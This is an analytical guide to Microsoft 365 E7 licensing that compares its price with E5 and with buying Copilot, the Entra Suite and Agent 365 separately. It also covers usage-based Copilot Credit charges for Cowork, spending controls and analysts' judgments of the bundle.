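In November 2025 Microsoft planned a licence for each agent that had its own account, email address and place in the organisation chart, according to SAMexpert's *Agent 365*. By March 2026 it had switched to licensing people. Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 2 April 2026* (2026) described licences only for users on whose behalf an agent acts, and at the release in May Microsoft added people who manage or sponsor agents.

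The July version of the FAQ requires a licence for two groups:

- users who delegate their own access to an agent;
- the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent that has its own access.

Microsoft only recommends licences for others who use agents. But in the same document it states that anyone who "interacts with" an agent needs a licence if the agent uses Agent 365's premium functions. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and one HR agent with its own access, which answers everybody's questions about holidays and uses the premium functions. The company would need only a licence for the agent's owner under the narrower rule, at $15 a month, but 10,000 licences under the broader one, at $150,000 a month.

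Microsoft has not drawn a clear line between the two kinds of agent either. In March a customer asked about an agent that starts from a user's request but later continues without the user, under its own identity. Microsoft (2026) replied that the distinction depends on the agent's identity, its authorisation and how it carries out its actions, and that E7 covers both kinds. That answer is enough for a company that gives everyone E7, but one that buys only some licences still has to work out whether the user or the agent's sponsor needs one.

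According to Microsoft's FAQ, a company with 5,000 users on E3 and Copilot, for example, cannot get Agent 365 for any of them. Yet *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026) shows that in August Microsoft's technical instructions for access rules allowed Agent 365 with E3. Older contracts may explain part of this discrepancy, because customers who signed before Microsoft introduced the E5 requirement can keep their terms until renewal.

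Microsoft admits that its guidance may be hard to apply because customers have limited means of seeing which users interact with which agents. It recommends two reports in the admin center, neither of which requires an Agent 365 licence. One counts the people who used agents in Copilot during the past 30 days, and the other lists the owners of agents in the registry. Together they give a reasonable first estimate. The FAQ is not binding, and Microsoft notes that the customer's agreement takes precedence over it.

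Microsoft says it licenses Agent 365 per user because every agent has a human user, owner or sponsor, and because companies find it easier to budget for people. One licence covers all of a person's agents, with no fixed limit on how many. Under the narrower rule, three engineers who look after 2,000 agents with their own access would therefore need three licences. Under the broader rule, a large workforce that shares a single agent might need thousands. The cost of governing agents does not rise with each new agent, although Microsoft says there are no usage-based charges for Agent 365 "yet".

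### The Entra Suite

Most of the Entra Suite concerns people, not agents. It has three main parts. Entra ID Governance manages which systems and applications each person can use, and can withdraw access when it is no longer needed. Entra Private Access connects people outside the office network to internal applications, as a VPN does. Entra Internet Access filters web traffic. Office 365 for IT Pros also counts as part of the suite Entra ID P2, the higher edition of Microsoft's account service.

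Miller finds the Entra Suite's exact value in E7 unclear. He sees some potential for using it with agents, since a company could use ID Governance to manage which systems an agent can connect to, and perhaps Private Access to let an outside agent reach an internal system. But by September 2026, more than two years after the suite's release, Directions on Microsoft had seen little customer uptake or interest.

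Agent 365 also overlaps with the Entra Suite, since Microsoft lists identity governance and network controls for agents among the functions of the Agent 365 licence. The Entra Suite may add control over the network traffic of agents on employees' computers. Microsoft's FAQ refers customers to the Entra Suite or separate Entra products for this, but Pozin and Baroudi presented it at launch as part of Agent 365, provided the computer has Microsoft's Global Secure Access software. A buyer can reasonably treat the Entra Suite as a product for managing employees' access, and any benefit for agents as a bonus.

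### Signs that an organisation needs them now

The free registry gives an organisation a good idea of whether it needs the rest of Agent 365. The case for buying is strong if the registry contains agents that have their own access and can send messages or change records, especially if some have no owner. It is stronger still if teams build agents on several platforms, or if staff run programs such as OpenClaw on computers that hold sensitive data. The organisation also needs someone with time to deal with the alerts, because much of the response is still manual.

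An organisation can probably wait if most of its registered agents are Microsoft's own or simple assistants that only look up information. Office 365 for IT Pros considers E7 premature for companies that have not started building agents. Waiting also makes sense if a company would buy Agent 365 mainly for a function still in preview, or if its staff have E3 and would first have to move to a more expensive plan.

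The Entra Suite is worth having now if a company wants to replace its VPN, or if employees who change roles often keep access they no longer need. It adds little if another supplier already handles remote access, web filtering and access reviews, and the company has no plans to switch.

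## Working out the price against E5 and against buying the parts

At list price, E7 costs $39 more per user per month than E5, or $468 more a year. It adds Copilot, the Entra Suite and Agent 365, which together cost more than $39 a month when bought separately. A customer that needs only one of them usually pays less by adding it to E5.

### List prices before and after July 2026

The table gives monthly prices per user, before tax. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils E7 Suite, Copilot Cowork In Enterprise AI Push* lists the lower Entra Suite price for E5 customers and the prices without Teams.

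| Product | Before 1 July 2026 | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | $36 | $39 |
| E3 without Teams | $27.45 | $30.45 |
| E5 | $57 | $60 |
| E5 without Teams | $48.45 | $51.45 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 | $30 |
| Entra Suite | $12 ($9 with E5) | $12 ($9 with E5) |
| Agent 365 | $15 | $15 |
| E7 | $99 | $99 |
| E7 without Teams | $90.45 | $90.45 |

E7 costs 65% more than E5 does at E5's new price. For a customer that still pays $57 for E5 under an older agreement, the difference is $42, or 74%. A customer on E3 would pay $60 more, for a total of about two and a half times its present price. Leaving out Teams saves $8.55 on each of the three tiers, so the dollar differences between them stay the same.

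The July price rise narrowed the gap between E5 and E7 from $42 to $39, which made E7 look like better value without making it cheaper. Microsoft justified the increase by adding features to the suites, including more device management tools from Intune. But all customers on the affected plans get these additions, whatever price they pay (Microsoft, 2026), and the changes to E5 also apply to E7, so the additions are no reason to choose one tier over the other.

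Exchange rates also affect the price for customers outside the United States. Microsoft cut its euro prices for business cloud services by 7.4% in February 2026 because the dollar had weakened, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 E7 Promotions*. Starting on 1 January 2027, it will adjust local prices every January, according to Cloud Factory's *FY27 kicks in* (2026). A European company comparing quotes now should check whether they will still apply after that date.

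Mike Wilson of Interlink Cloud Advisors, which sells Microsoft products, told CRN that software costs little compared with what employers pay their staff. He was defending the July increase, but the argument applies to E7 too. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, the extra $39 pays for itself once E7 saves that person about 47 minutes a month. The company pays the same for every E7 user, but saving that much time is much easier for someone who writes reports all day than for someone who rarely opens Copilot.

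### Why the published discounts differ

Althoff said at the launch that E7 was "priced below purchasing these capabilities à la carte". That is true of the full set, but published estimates of the saving range from 13% to 28%. They differ because they are based on different prices for E5 and the Entra Suite, and because some measure the saving against the whole package and others against the three additions alone.

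The $9 price for the Entra Suite is easy to miss because Microsoft advertises the suite at $12. Microsoft mentions "special pricing" for E5 customers on its Entra product page but tells them to ask a sales representative for details. Licensing School's *Microsoft Entra Suite* describes a separate add-on for users who already have Entra ID P2, which comes with E5. The price is probably lower because those users have already paid for P2.

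Four totals are possible for E5 and the three additions:

| E5 price | Entra Suite price | Total for the parts | Saving with E7 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $57 | $9 | $111 | $12 | 10.8% |
| $57 | $12 | $114 | $15 | 13.2% |
| $60 | $9 | $114 | $15 | 13.2% |
| $60 | $12 | $117 | $18 | 15.4% |

Microsoft's own comparison, which Office Watch calls "self-serving", arrives at $117. It combines the new E5 price with the full price of the Entra Suite, although anyone who buys the parts on top of E5 qualifies for the lower one. For a new purchase today, $114 is the better basis. (Office Watch and Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month "E7" tier for Microsoft 365 Enterprise* both put the saving at about 17%, which does not follow from the $117 they cite.)

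Gartner calculated a discount of 13.2%. Two rows of the table produce that figure, so Gartner may have used either the old E5 price with the full Entra price or the new E5 price with the reduced one. Miller's calculation leaves out E5, so it puts the same $15 discount at 28%. Copilot, Agent 365 and the Entra Suite at $9 cost $54 together, and E7 adds them to E5 for $39, which is 28% less. Miller's percentage is more useful to a company that will keep E5 in any case, because it measures the discount only on the products the company would add.

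Gartner also calculated that E3 costs 14.5% less than its components and E5 16.4% less, so E7, the most expensive tier, has the smallest discount. Windows Central's *A new premium Microsoft 365 'E7' plan pushes more agentic Copilot AI* quotes Gartner's view that "bigger bundles should get bigger discounts". This is reasonable because customers are more likely to pay for products they don't use when a bundle contains more of them, and a larger discount would compensate for that.

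The difference is small, though. To match E5's 16.4% discount on parts worth $114, E7 would have to cost about $95.30, which is $3.70 less than its actual price. The ranking of the discounts also depends on the prices used. On Microsoft's total of $117, E7's discount is 15.4%, which is above Gartner's figure for E3 but still below the one for E5. A user who does not need Agent 365 loses far more by paying for it than from the $3.70 difference.

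### When E7 is the cheaper purchase

The next table compares E7 with the combinations a customer could buy instead, at current list prices and with the Entra Suite at $9.

| What the user needs | Bought separately | E7 at $99 |
|---|---|---|
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | $9 more |
| E5, Entra Suite and Agent 365 | $84 | $15 more |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite | $99 | Same price |
| E5, Copilot and Agent 365 | $105 | $6 less |
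| All four | $114 | $15 less |

E7 saves money only for a user who needs both Copilot and Agent 365. If the user needs Copilot and the Entra Suite, E7 costs the same as buying the parts separately and includes Agent 365 for free. A customer that had to pay the full $12 for the Entra Suite would pay $102 for that combination, $3 more than for E7.

E7 always costs more than buying the parts separately if a company doesn't want Copilot. Even a company that buys the Entra Suite and Agent 365 for everyone pays $84 per user for the separate parts, or $87 with the Entra Suite at full price.

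The offer is most attractive to customers who already pay for E5 and Copilot. For another $9 they get two products that would cost them $24 separately. schneider.im reports that a customer can merge a Copilot licence and an E3 or E5 licence into one E7 licence in the middle of a term. The value of the upgrade depends on whether anyone will use the Entra Suite or the paid functions of Agent 365.

A customer that still pays $57 for E5 has less reason to switch. E5 with Copilot and the Entra Suite costs it $96, which is $3 less than E7. If it needs all four products, E7 saves $12 instead of $15. Such a customer may do better to add what it needs now and compare again at renewal, when its E5 price goes up.

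E3 customers need a different comparison, because with E7 they would also be paying for E5's security and compliance features. E3 with Copilot costs $69 per user. Adding the Entra Suite brings that to $81, because E3 customers do not get the reduced Entra price. For a company content with E3, E7 costs $30 more per user than E3 with Copilot, so the choice depends first on whether it wants E5 at all.

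### An example with 1,000 employees

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees on E5 at $60, and 300 of them need Copilot. These are its main options at list price:

| Option | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| E5 for all, Copilot for 300 | $69,000 | $828,000 |
| E7 for 300, E5 for 700 | $71,700 | $860,400 |
| E5 for all, with Copilot, Entra Suite and Agent 365 bought separately for 300 | $76,200 | $914,400 |
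| E7 for all | $99,000 | $1,188,000 |

If the company needs only Copilot, it should buy 300 Copilot licences and keep E5. Giving those 300 people E7 instead costs $2,700 more a month. That is a reasonable price if they will all use the Entra Suite and Agent 365, which would add $7,200 a month if bought separately.

E7 for everyone costs $27,300 a month more than E7 for 300, and the whole difference is spent on the 700 people who do not need Copilot. If those 700 needed the Entra Suite and Agent 365, the company could put the 300 on E7 and buy the two products as add-ons for the rest. The total would be $88,500 a month, $10,500 less than E7 for everyone.

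The cheapest arrangement may involve very few E7 licences. If only 20 of the 300 Copilot users need Agent 365, because they own or manage the company's agents, and nobody needs the Entra Suite, the company could buy E7 for those 20, E5 and Copilot for the other 280, and E5 alone for everyone else. That would cost $69,180 a month, only $180 more than the first option in the table. But Microsoft's rules on who needs an Agent 365 licence are unclear, and the company has to settle that question before relying on such a small number. If the broader reading applies and all 300 need one, E7 for the 300 would bring the total to $71,700 a month, compared with $73,500 for E5 with the two add-ons.

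The differences are larger for a company on E3. E3 for 1,000 people with Copilot for 300 costs $48,000 a month, so moving everyone to E7 would more than double the bill. These totals exclude usage charges, such as those for Copilot Cowork.

### The launch promotions and what remains of them

Licensing School reported in March that Microsoft planned three launch promotions with discounts of 10% to 20%. Those that resellers listed from May offered 10% or 15%. They applied only to purchases through the Cloud Solution Provider program, in which customers buy from a reseller, so a company with an Enterprise Agreement had to negotiate its own discount.

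With a one-year commitment, customers got 10% off for at least 10 licences and 15% off for at least 100. With a three-year commitment, they got 15% off for at least 300. The promotions covered new purchases, renewals and mid-term upgrades, and customers who had already had a discount on E5 were still eligible.

At 15% off, E7 cost $84.15, less than the list price of E5 and Copilot together. But Microsoft (2026) also offered resellers' customers 15% to 40% off Copilot until 30 June, and Cloud Factory lists smaller discounts for July to September. The table shows whether E7 or E5 plus Copilot was cheaper for a customer that paid list price for E5 and qualified for the Copilot discount for its size.

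| Licences bought | E7, May to September | E5 and Copilot, May and June | E5 and Copilot, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $89.10 | $82.50 | $90.00 |
| 100 | $84.15 | $81.00 | $90.00 |
| 300 | $84.15 | $78.00 | $85.50 |
| 1,000 | $84.15 | $75.00 | $81.00 |

In May and June, E5 with Copilot was cheaper than E7 for any number of licences, so a customer that wanted only Copilot was better off without E7. From July, E7 was cheaper for purchases of up to several hundred licences, because the price of E5 had gone up and Microsoft had reduced or ended the Copilot discounts. Customers new to E5 were an exception because they could get 15% off it, which lowered its price to $51 and made E5 with Copilot cheaper than E7 again.

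The E7 promotions have ended, three months earlier than Microsoft first planned. Schneider.im and Cloud Factory gave 31 December 2026 as the last day. According to SoftwareOne's *Partner Licensing Updates*, Microsoft announced on 3 August that it would withdraw the promotions on 1 October, so customers had to buy by 30 September. TrustedTech's *The Ultimate List of Microsoft 365 Promotions and Discounts* (2026) confirmed in late October that the promotions for E7, E5 and the enterprise version of Copilot had all stopped on that date. Budgets based on the schneider.im and Cloud Factory pages will be too low.

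Customers who bought in time keep their price until their term ends. For those with a one-year subscription at $84.15, renewing at list price would raise the price by almost 18%, or about $53,500 a year for a company with 300 licences. A three-year subscription delays that increase until 2029 but commits the company to E7 until then.

One offer for E7 customers runs until 31 December. According to TrustedTech, a customer gets up to five free capacity packs for Copilot Studio if it buys at least five annual packs, buys at least 300 new annual E7 licences through a reseller and switches on usage-based billing. The packs contain credits for metered AI use, so they don't reduce the $99 price. The offer is worth considering only if the company already expects to use that many credits.

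Microsoft still discounts E3. Until the end of December, selected customers get 20% off with a one-year commitment, and until June 2027, eligible new customers who buy at least 300 licences can get 30% off. At 30% off, E3 would cost about $27, and E7 would cost more than three and a half times as much, although the final price depends on the reseller.

Resellers now have more reason to recommend the expensive tiers. Since 1 October, Microsoft has paid eligible distributors and direct resellers an extra margin for growth in sales of products including Copilot, E5 and E7. It says customers' prices stay the same. A reseller could give up part of this margin to win an order, so a customer can reasonably ask for a discount even though the official promotions are over.

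## Estimating the usage charges that come on top of $99

An E7 customer knows its licence bill in advance but not its usage charges, which depend on what employees ask Copilot to do. For a frequent user of Cowork, these charges can exceed the price of the licence.

### What the licence covers and what costs extra

When Microsoft released Cowork in June 2026, the Copilot licence covered chat, Copilot in the Office applications, Microsoft's own agents such as Researcher and Analyst, and agents that employees made in Agent Builder. Cowork cost extra. On the same day, Microsoft began to charge for the Work IQ APIs, which let other software draw on a company's emails, files and meetings. Copilot itself uses Work IQ at no extra cost. According to Microsoft (2026), a company pays when it builds an agent that calls these APIs or uses another supplier's agent that does.

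In September Microsoft announced charges for more features. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) summarises the new rules, and the table compares them with the June rules.

| Use of Copilot | June 2026 | After the September revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Office applications, Researcher and Analyst | Included | Included, up to a usage limit |
| Cowork | Charged by use | Charged by use |
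| Work IQ APIs | Charged by use | Charged by use |
| Code and Autopilot | – | Charged by use |
| The most capable models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra | – | Charged by use |
| Some SharePoint functions, such as image generation and site reports | – | Charged by use from 30 September |

The usage limit can affect people who never open Cowork. *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) reproduces the message Copilot shows to someone who has used up the Opus allowance: "Keep using Opus with credits". If the company hasn't enabled credits, employees can see the advanced features but can't use them, and the company pays nothing.

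The cost of an agent built in Copilot Studio depends on its harness. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* describes three. Employees with a Copilot licence can run agents on the Standard and Copilot Chat harnesses without extra charge, within fair-use limits. Agents on the GitHub Copilot harness, which Microsoft recommends for automating whole business processes, cost money both to build with AI and to run. A company therefore needs to know which harness its developers plan to use before it budgets for an agent.

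More charges are likely. In late November, Niiranen found that his tenant listed 14 services that could use credits. Microsoft's guide to the charges had grown from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months. Microsoft warns in *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* that it may add more usage-based services over time.

### Whether E7 includes any credits

Microsoft measures usage in Copilot Credits, and E7 comes with none. Shelton's *Meter Made* (2026), written for Directions on Microsoft, states that E7 "includes the Copilot seat, not the credits". Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) does not mention E7, but it states that the Copilot subscription includes no entitlement to Cowork and that the Copilot licence does not cover the Work IQ APIs. The same rules should apply to E7 because it provides the Copilot licence.

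Resellers can offer some E7 customers free credit packs until 31 December, but this promotion is not part of the licence. Since the guide is not a contract, a customer told by a salesperson that the licence includes credits should ask for them to be written into its agreement.

### How Microsoft prices a task

One Copilot Credit costs $0.01 at the pay-as-you-go rate. Microsoft calculates the price of a Cowork task from four inputs:

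- the AI model that does the work;
- context retrieval, such as finding the email thread with a customer;
- tool calls, such as creating a workbook or booking an appointment;
- runtime, the cloud computing that keeps the task going.

The guide lists no separate rates for these inputs in Cowork, so customers have to use Microsoft's estimates for whole tasks. The bands and examples below come from Millward, except for the lower limit of 100 credits.

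| Task | Credits | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 to 300 | $1 to $3 | A weekly status update for a team |
| Medium | Up to 700 | Up to $7 | A briefing, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting |
| Heavy | More than 700 | More than $7 | Reports based on months of product usage data |

Microsoft calls these rough planning estimates, and it revised them within weeks. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) reports that in July the minimum for a light task rose from 70 credits to 100, while the threshold for a heavy one fell from 1,500 to 700. Microsoft based its original estimates on Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may use more or fewer credits for the same work. Heavy tasks are the hardest to budget for because they have no upper limit.

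Each tool call through the Work IQ APIs costs 0.1 credit, so 1,000 calls cost $1. Searching and reasoning over company data adds a variable charge. Users in the Frontier program can also build small apps in Cowork, for an estimated 250 to 1,350 credits or more per app. Hosting then costs 10 to 50 credits a month for a small team's app and 3,000 to 5,000 for one that a whole business unit uses.

Customers can buy credits in advance at a discount. The table lists the annual plans in Microsoft's guidance and the monthly capacity pack that Microsoft describes.

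| Payment option | Price | Cost per credit | Unused credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go | Actual use, billed monthly | 1 cent | None |
| Capacity pack | $200 a month for 25,000 credits | 0.8 cents | Expire each month |
| Smallest annual plan | $2,850 for 300,000 credits | 0.95 cents | Expire after a year |
| Largest annual plan | $2.4 million for 300 million credits | 0.8 cents | Expire after a year |

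A capacity pack offers the same discount as the largest annual plan, but it saves money only if the company uses more than 20,000 of its 25,000 credits each month. The smallest annual plan saves money only if the company uses more than 95% of its credits. A company with no record of its usage should pay as it goes for a few months first. It should also check that the packs are still on sale, because Licensing School noticed in July that Microsoft was gradually removing them from its licensing guides.

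Companies that have committed to spending a certain amount on Azure can count pay-as-you-go credits and annual plans towards that commitment. For a company that would otherwise fall short, the real cost of Cowork may be lower than the amount billed.

### From one user to a workforce

Suppose an analyst with an E7 licence gives Cowork 30 tasks in a month. Suppose also that each light or medium task costs the maximum for its band and each heavy task uses 1,000 credits.

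| Tasks | Credits per task | Total credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light | 300 | 6,000 | $60 |
| 8 medium | 700 | 5,600 | $56 |
| 2 heavy | 1,000 | 2,000 | $20 |
| Total | | 13,600 | $136 |

The analyst's usage costs $136 a month, $37 more than the $99 licence, which brings the total to $235. A colleague who runs only 10 light tasks adds at most $30 in usage charges.

The same analyst could cost much less. If every task were at the bottom of its band, the total would be about 5,800 credits, or $58. One of Microsoft's own examples also suggests that ordinary tasks cost less than the maximum. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reports Microsoft's estimate of what a user can do with 4,000 credits a month:

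- prepare for and follow up on four customer meetings;
- sort an inbox four times;
- review sales risks four times;
- answer two requests for proposals;
- make one pitch deck.

That is 15 tasks averaging about 267 credits each. The example may be optimistic, because Microsoft classes meeting preparation as a medium task, which can use up to 700 credits. A company should measure a sample of its own tasks before relying on either figure.

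A demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November was far more expensive. Althoff spent two hours preparing a speech with Copilot and used about 10,000 credits, or $100. Copilot researched the subject, outlined the speech, made the slides and a customer tracker, and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff also set up an Autopilot agent to keep the material up to date. The session used almost three quarters as many credits as the analyst does in a month, but few employees will use so many features in one afternoon.

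Shelton notes, however, that most of the work was ordinary: research, an outline, slides and a spreadsheet. Quickenden (2026) writes in *AI Economics* that $100 could be a bargain for the result, since Althoff did not have to call his team into meetings on a Sunday, but also asks whether time spent watching the AI work should count as part of the cost. At $50 an hour, the two hours Althoff spent would double the price.

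Microsoft's method for estimating a whole workforce's usage charges is to divide the Cowork users into groups with similar habits, estimate how many light, medium and heavy tasks each group will run, and multiply those numbers by an average price per task. The next table applies this method to the company in the earlier price example, which has 1,000 employees and gives E7 to 300 of them. It assumes that 150 of the 300 use Cowork, and that 30 of those 150 work like the analyst.

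| Group | People | Monthly cost per person | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 30 | $136 | $4,080 |
| Light users | 120 | $30 | $3,600 |
| People who do not use Cowork | 150 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 300 | | $7,680 |

Usage adds 26% to the $29,700 the company pays each month for its 300 licences. The 30 frequent users account for more than half of the usage charge. If 30 of the people who don't use Cowork started using it like the analyst, the monthly usage charge would rise to $11,760. The number of frequent users therefore matters more to the budget than the number of licences, and it is harder to predict.

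Shelton makes a similar calculation for 6,000 employees. If each had one session like Althoff's every month, the usage would cost $7.2 million a year, slightly more than 6,000 E7 licences at list price. If only one employee in ten had such a session, but every week, the usage would cost $3.12 million a year. Both scenarios assume unusually expensive sessions, so they are more useful for setting a limit than for forecasting the bill.

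### Spending limits and how overspending shows

Cowork is off by default. Before anyone can use it, an administrator has to enable it and create a spending policy that sets who can use credits, for which services and up to what amount. Microsoft also currently lists enabling Anthropic's models as a requirement, so a European company that keeps Claude off because of the data rules should check whether Cowork will work.

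Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* describes the settings as of June. The default policy covers everyone in the organisation. Administrators can leave its monthly spending unlimited, and limits for individual users are optional, though Microsoft recommends them. The policy also allows new paid services automatically unless an administrator turns that setting off. Niiranen asks who would be "reckless enough" to leave it on.

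When users reach a limit, they lose access to the paid services until the first of the next month. They can ask for more credits from inside Cowork. Buying credits in advance does not limit spending, because Microsoft charges the pay-as-you-go rate once the prepaid credits run out.

In the example above, the company could allow the 30 frequent users 15,000 credits each and the other 270 3,000 each, which would cap its bill at $12,600 a month. A limit of 3,000 for everyone would reduce that to $9,000, but the analyst might lose access to Cowork in the first or second week.

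Overspending first shows up in the admin center or an email alert. Administrators choose the spending level that triggers an alert, and the emails continue weekly until the month ends or someone changes the limit. Administrators can also ask for a warning when a user reaches 70% of a personal limit. The dashboard lists policies and users close to their limits, breaks down spending by user, group and service, and charts it over time, so a sudden rise is visible. Pay-as-you-go bills arrive at the end of the month, and a company that has no limits and ignores the alerts may not notice a problem until then.

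These controls are better than those available before E7. In *Understanding Pay as You Go Billing for M365 Copilot “Lite” Agents*, Berry (2025) warned in December that Microsoft had not finished its cost controls for simple agents and that costs could overrun. Shelton reports that by Ignite, Microsoft could show limits for individual agents, departments and people, including hard caps that stop its own agents.

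Microsoft has chosen a different default, which does not apply to E7, for Copilot Business, its product for organisations with up to 300 seats. It planned to enable usage charges automatically for new purchases through a reseller from 1 December, postponed from 2 November. Each user has a monthly limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, which the reseller can change or set to zero. A business with 100 users could therefore owe up to $4,000 a month without anyone having chosen to turn the charges on.

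### The cost comparison with Claude Cowork

Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork costs 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork with its Microsoft 365 connector. The claim comes from the June test, in which Microsoft's own staff did 125 runs on 12 prompts. If they divided the runs evenly, each product ran each prompt about five times. That may be enough to measure the cost of those 12 prompts, but not to establish an average for general office work.

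All the prompts involved work data, and the test used each product's access to Microsoft 365, so it cannot show which product is cheaper for files on an employee's own computer or for data in Google Drive or Salesforce. Both products used Opus 4.8, so the test also doesn't show how they compare when users choose newer or cheaper models.

Microsoft calculated the cost of its own product from internal logs and that of Claude Cowork from Anthropic's public API rates, which software developers pay according to how much text a model processes. But in March people could also use Claude Cowork with a $20 monthly subscription, so they would not necessarily pay API rates for every task. The method is more realistic for large companies. *Understanding M365 E7* (Shelton, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic changed its enterprise pricing to a lower fee per user plus a compulsory commitment to pay for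 usage.

The comparison leaves out licence fees, which matter less to an E7 customer because it has already paid for Copilot. It also leaves out quality. If Copilot Cowork cost 35% less per attempt but needed two attempts where Claude Cowork needed one, it would cost 30% more per completed task. A company that could use either product should run the same tasks in both and include the time employees spend on corrections in the cost.

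Millward reports that in September Microsoft argued more broadly that its $30 Copilot licence covers more than the $20 licences for Claude and ChatGPT, citing 15 everyday tasks that could lead to extra charges from Anthropic or OpenAI. Whether those tasks do so depends on how much each person uses the service, so the argument does not show that Copilot is cheaper for a typical employee.

### The argument over metering

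The September rules combine the per-user price that Spataro defended in March with the usage limits and meter that Nadella had predicted only days earlier. The fixed price covers everyday work, limits apply to heavy use of the licence, and long tasks are metered.

Microsoft defends the fixed price as a way to get more people to use AI. Millward reports that Nicole Herskowitz, a vice-president for Microsoft 365 and Copilot, argues that companies might ration AI if they had to pay for each task, leaving some employees without it. The same objection applies to Microsoft's own charges for Cowork, since Microsoft provides tools that let companies ration it by setting low limits or giving it only to selected departments.

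Microsoft has a good case for charging separately for long tasks. Copies of ordinary software cost almost nothing to supply, as Niiranen points out, but every AI task uses expensive computing power. In the example with 300 licences, usage averages $25.60 per person. If Microsoft included that amount in a fixed price, the 150 people who never open Cowork would pay it too, and frequent users would have no reason to choose a cheaper model or avoid unnecessary tasks.

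In April, before Cowork's release, Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that people were using copilots and agents too heavily for unlimited per-user licences to last, and that pay-as-you-go pricing was "becoming the norm". Microsoft had already announced usage charges for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers.

In June, after E7's release, Shelton warned that the $99 price was "only the down payment" on the cost of running E7 at scale. Microsoft took years to introduce the first significant paid add-ons to E5, but it began charging for Cowork and the Work IQ APIs less than two months after E7 went on sale. An Enterprise Agreement fixes the price of the licence, but Microsoft can introduce new paid services during the term.

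Shelton goes too far in saying that customers need the metered services to do the work E7 is sold for. A company can use Copilot in Word and Excel, govern its agents and manage employees' access without buying credits. The warning is more convincing for a company that chose E7 mainly for the long, independent tasks Microsoft demonstrated in March, because Cowork carries out those tasks and the licence does not cover them.

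Some resellers are less worried. John Snyder, who runs the reseller Net Friends, told Millward that the new default for Copilot Business was "unlikely to be a big deal" because affected customers already pay for Azure by usage. Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions said that the initial shock over Cowork's charges had subsided, and that explaining them to customers had become a new source of revenue. Neither side is neutral, because resellers earn money from this usage and Directions on Microsoft earns money by helping customers negotiate.

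Microsoft expects the cost of a given task to fall as models become cheaper, Cowork gets better at choosing among them, and searches and tool calls become more efficient, but the total bill may not fall. At Ignite, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that technology and finance chiefs were telling him their spending on AI was "going through the roof". He offered cheaper Microsoft models as the solution. Shelton objects that cheaper models do not limit how much work people give them, and cites a Gartner forecast that the computing cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as the price per unit of text falls.

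## How analysts and investors judged the bundle

Analysts who advise companies on buying software were mostly cautious about E7, while several who advise shareholders saw it as a reason for optimism. The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, because advisers to buyers consider whether an employee gets enough out of E7 to justify paying $468 a year more than for E5, and stock market analysts consider how many customers will pay that difference, which becomes Microsoft's revenue.

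How much Microsoft gains from an upgrade depends on what the customer had before. If 1% of its 450 million commercial seats moved from E5 to E7 at list price, Microsoft would take in about $2.1 billion more a year. If those users already had Copilot on top of E5, each would add only $9 a month, and the gain would be less than $500 million a year. E7 is worth most to shareholders if it reaches people who don't yet have Copilot, but the buyers' advisers thought it suited those people least.

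### The advisers to buyers

Gartner published two short reports on 9 March, one about E7 and one about Agent 365. Windows Central quotes its expectation that organisations would find E7's value "questionable for the majority of knowledge workers today". Its reasons included the small discount and doubt that most people needed everything in the bundle. According to TechTarget, Gartner told customers to ask for a discount that reflected, among other things, how many of their staff needed Agent 365 and the risk of buying it so soon.

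*First Take*, Gartner's report on Agent 365 (Goss, Martí and Wilson, 2026), advised clients to put off buying licences until the product matured, and gave the same advice to anyone considering E7 for the sake of Agent 365. The Register's account, which Briefly excerpts, adds a warning to be cautious and check existing contracts. This was awkward for Microsoft because, as The Star reported, Spataro had called the inclusion of Agent 365 a major selling point of E7.

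Gartner's case is strong for ordinary office workers. Copilot is the only one of the three additions they would knowingly use, and their employer can buy it separately for $30. But Gartner judged the products as they stood in March, before Agent 365 came out.

Miller, of Directions on Microsoft, compares E7 with the tiers below it and reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks E7 mainly suits people who already use Copilot and agents heavily or soon will. He expects it to have "very limited appeal" for everyone else, and he calls its price "a significant tax" on top of E5.

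Miller also expects Microsoft to press customers eventually to license E7 for everyone. Many of Agent 365's functions benefit the whole organisation rather than the licence holder, so Microsoft could argue that anyone who benefits from well-governed agents needs a licence, even if they don't use an agent directly. Miller says Microsoft used a similar strategy with E5. Microsoft's Agent 365 FAQ gives conflicting rules, and the broader one already covers anyone who interacts with certain agents, which makes his prediction more plausible.

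Will McKeon-White of Forrester, another research firm, liked the idea of Agent 365 but told TechTarget that E7's price was "a bit much, to be frank". He would want the price to include all potential spending on credits before giving E7 to everyone in an organisation. Microsoft instead began to charge for Cowork in June, so by his test the case for E7 is weaker now than when he spoke.

Matthew Flug of the research firm IDC commented only on how companies should govern agents. Gartner had suggested that companies would eventually need "guardian agents" to monitor other agents, which Flug thought would multiply the risk. He expects governance to become part of the platforms companies use to build agents. That would help Microsoft where customers use Copilot Studio. But it would also give Amazon, Google and Salesforce a reason to include their own controls, which would reduce the need for a separate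 product such as Agent 365.

Kirkpatrick and Montenegro (2026), in *Can Microsoft’s Frontier Suite Deliver AI Excellence at Scale?*, were more favourable. They work for Futurum, a research firm whose clients have included companies it writes about. They argue that Microsoft is right to sell AI together with security and control, because technology chiefs worry more about those than about small differences between models. In a 2025 Futurum survey, 79.3% of chief information officers named data security, leaks and privacy among their major concerns about AI.

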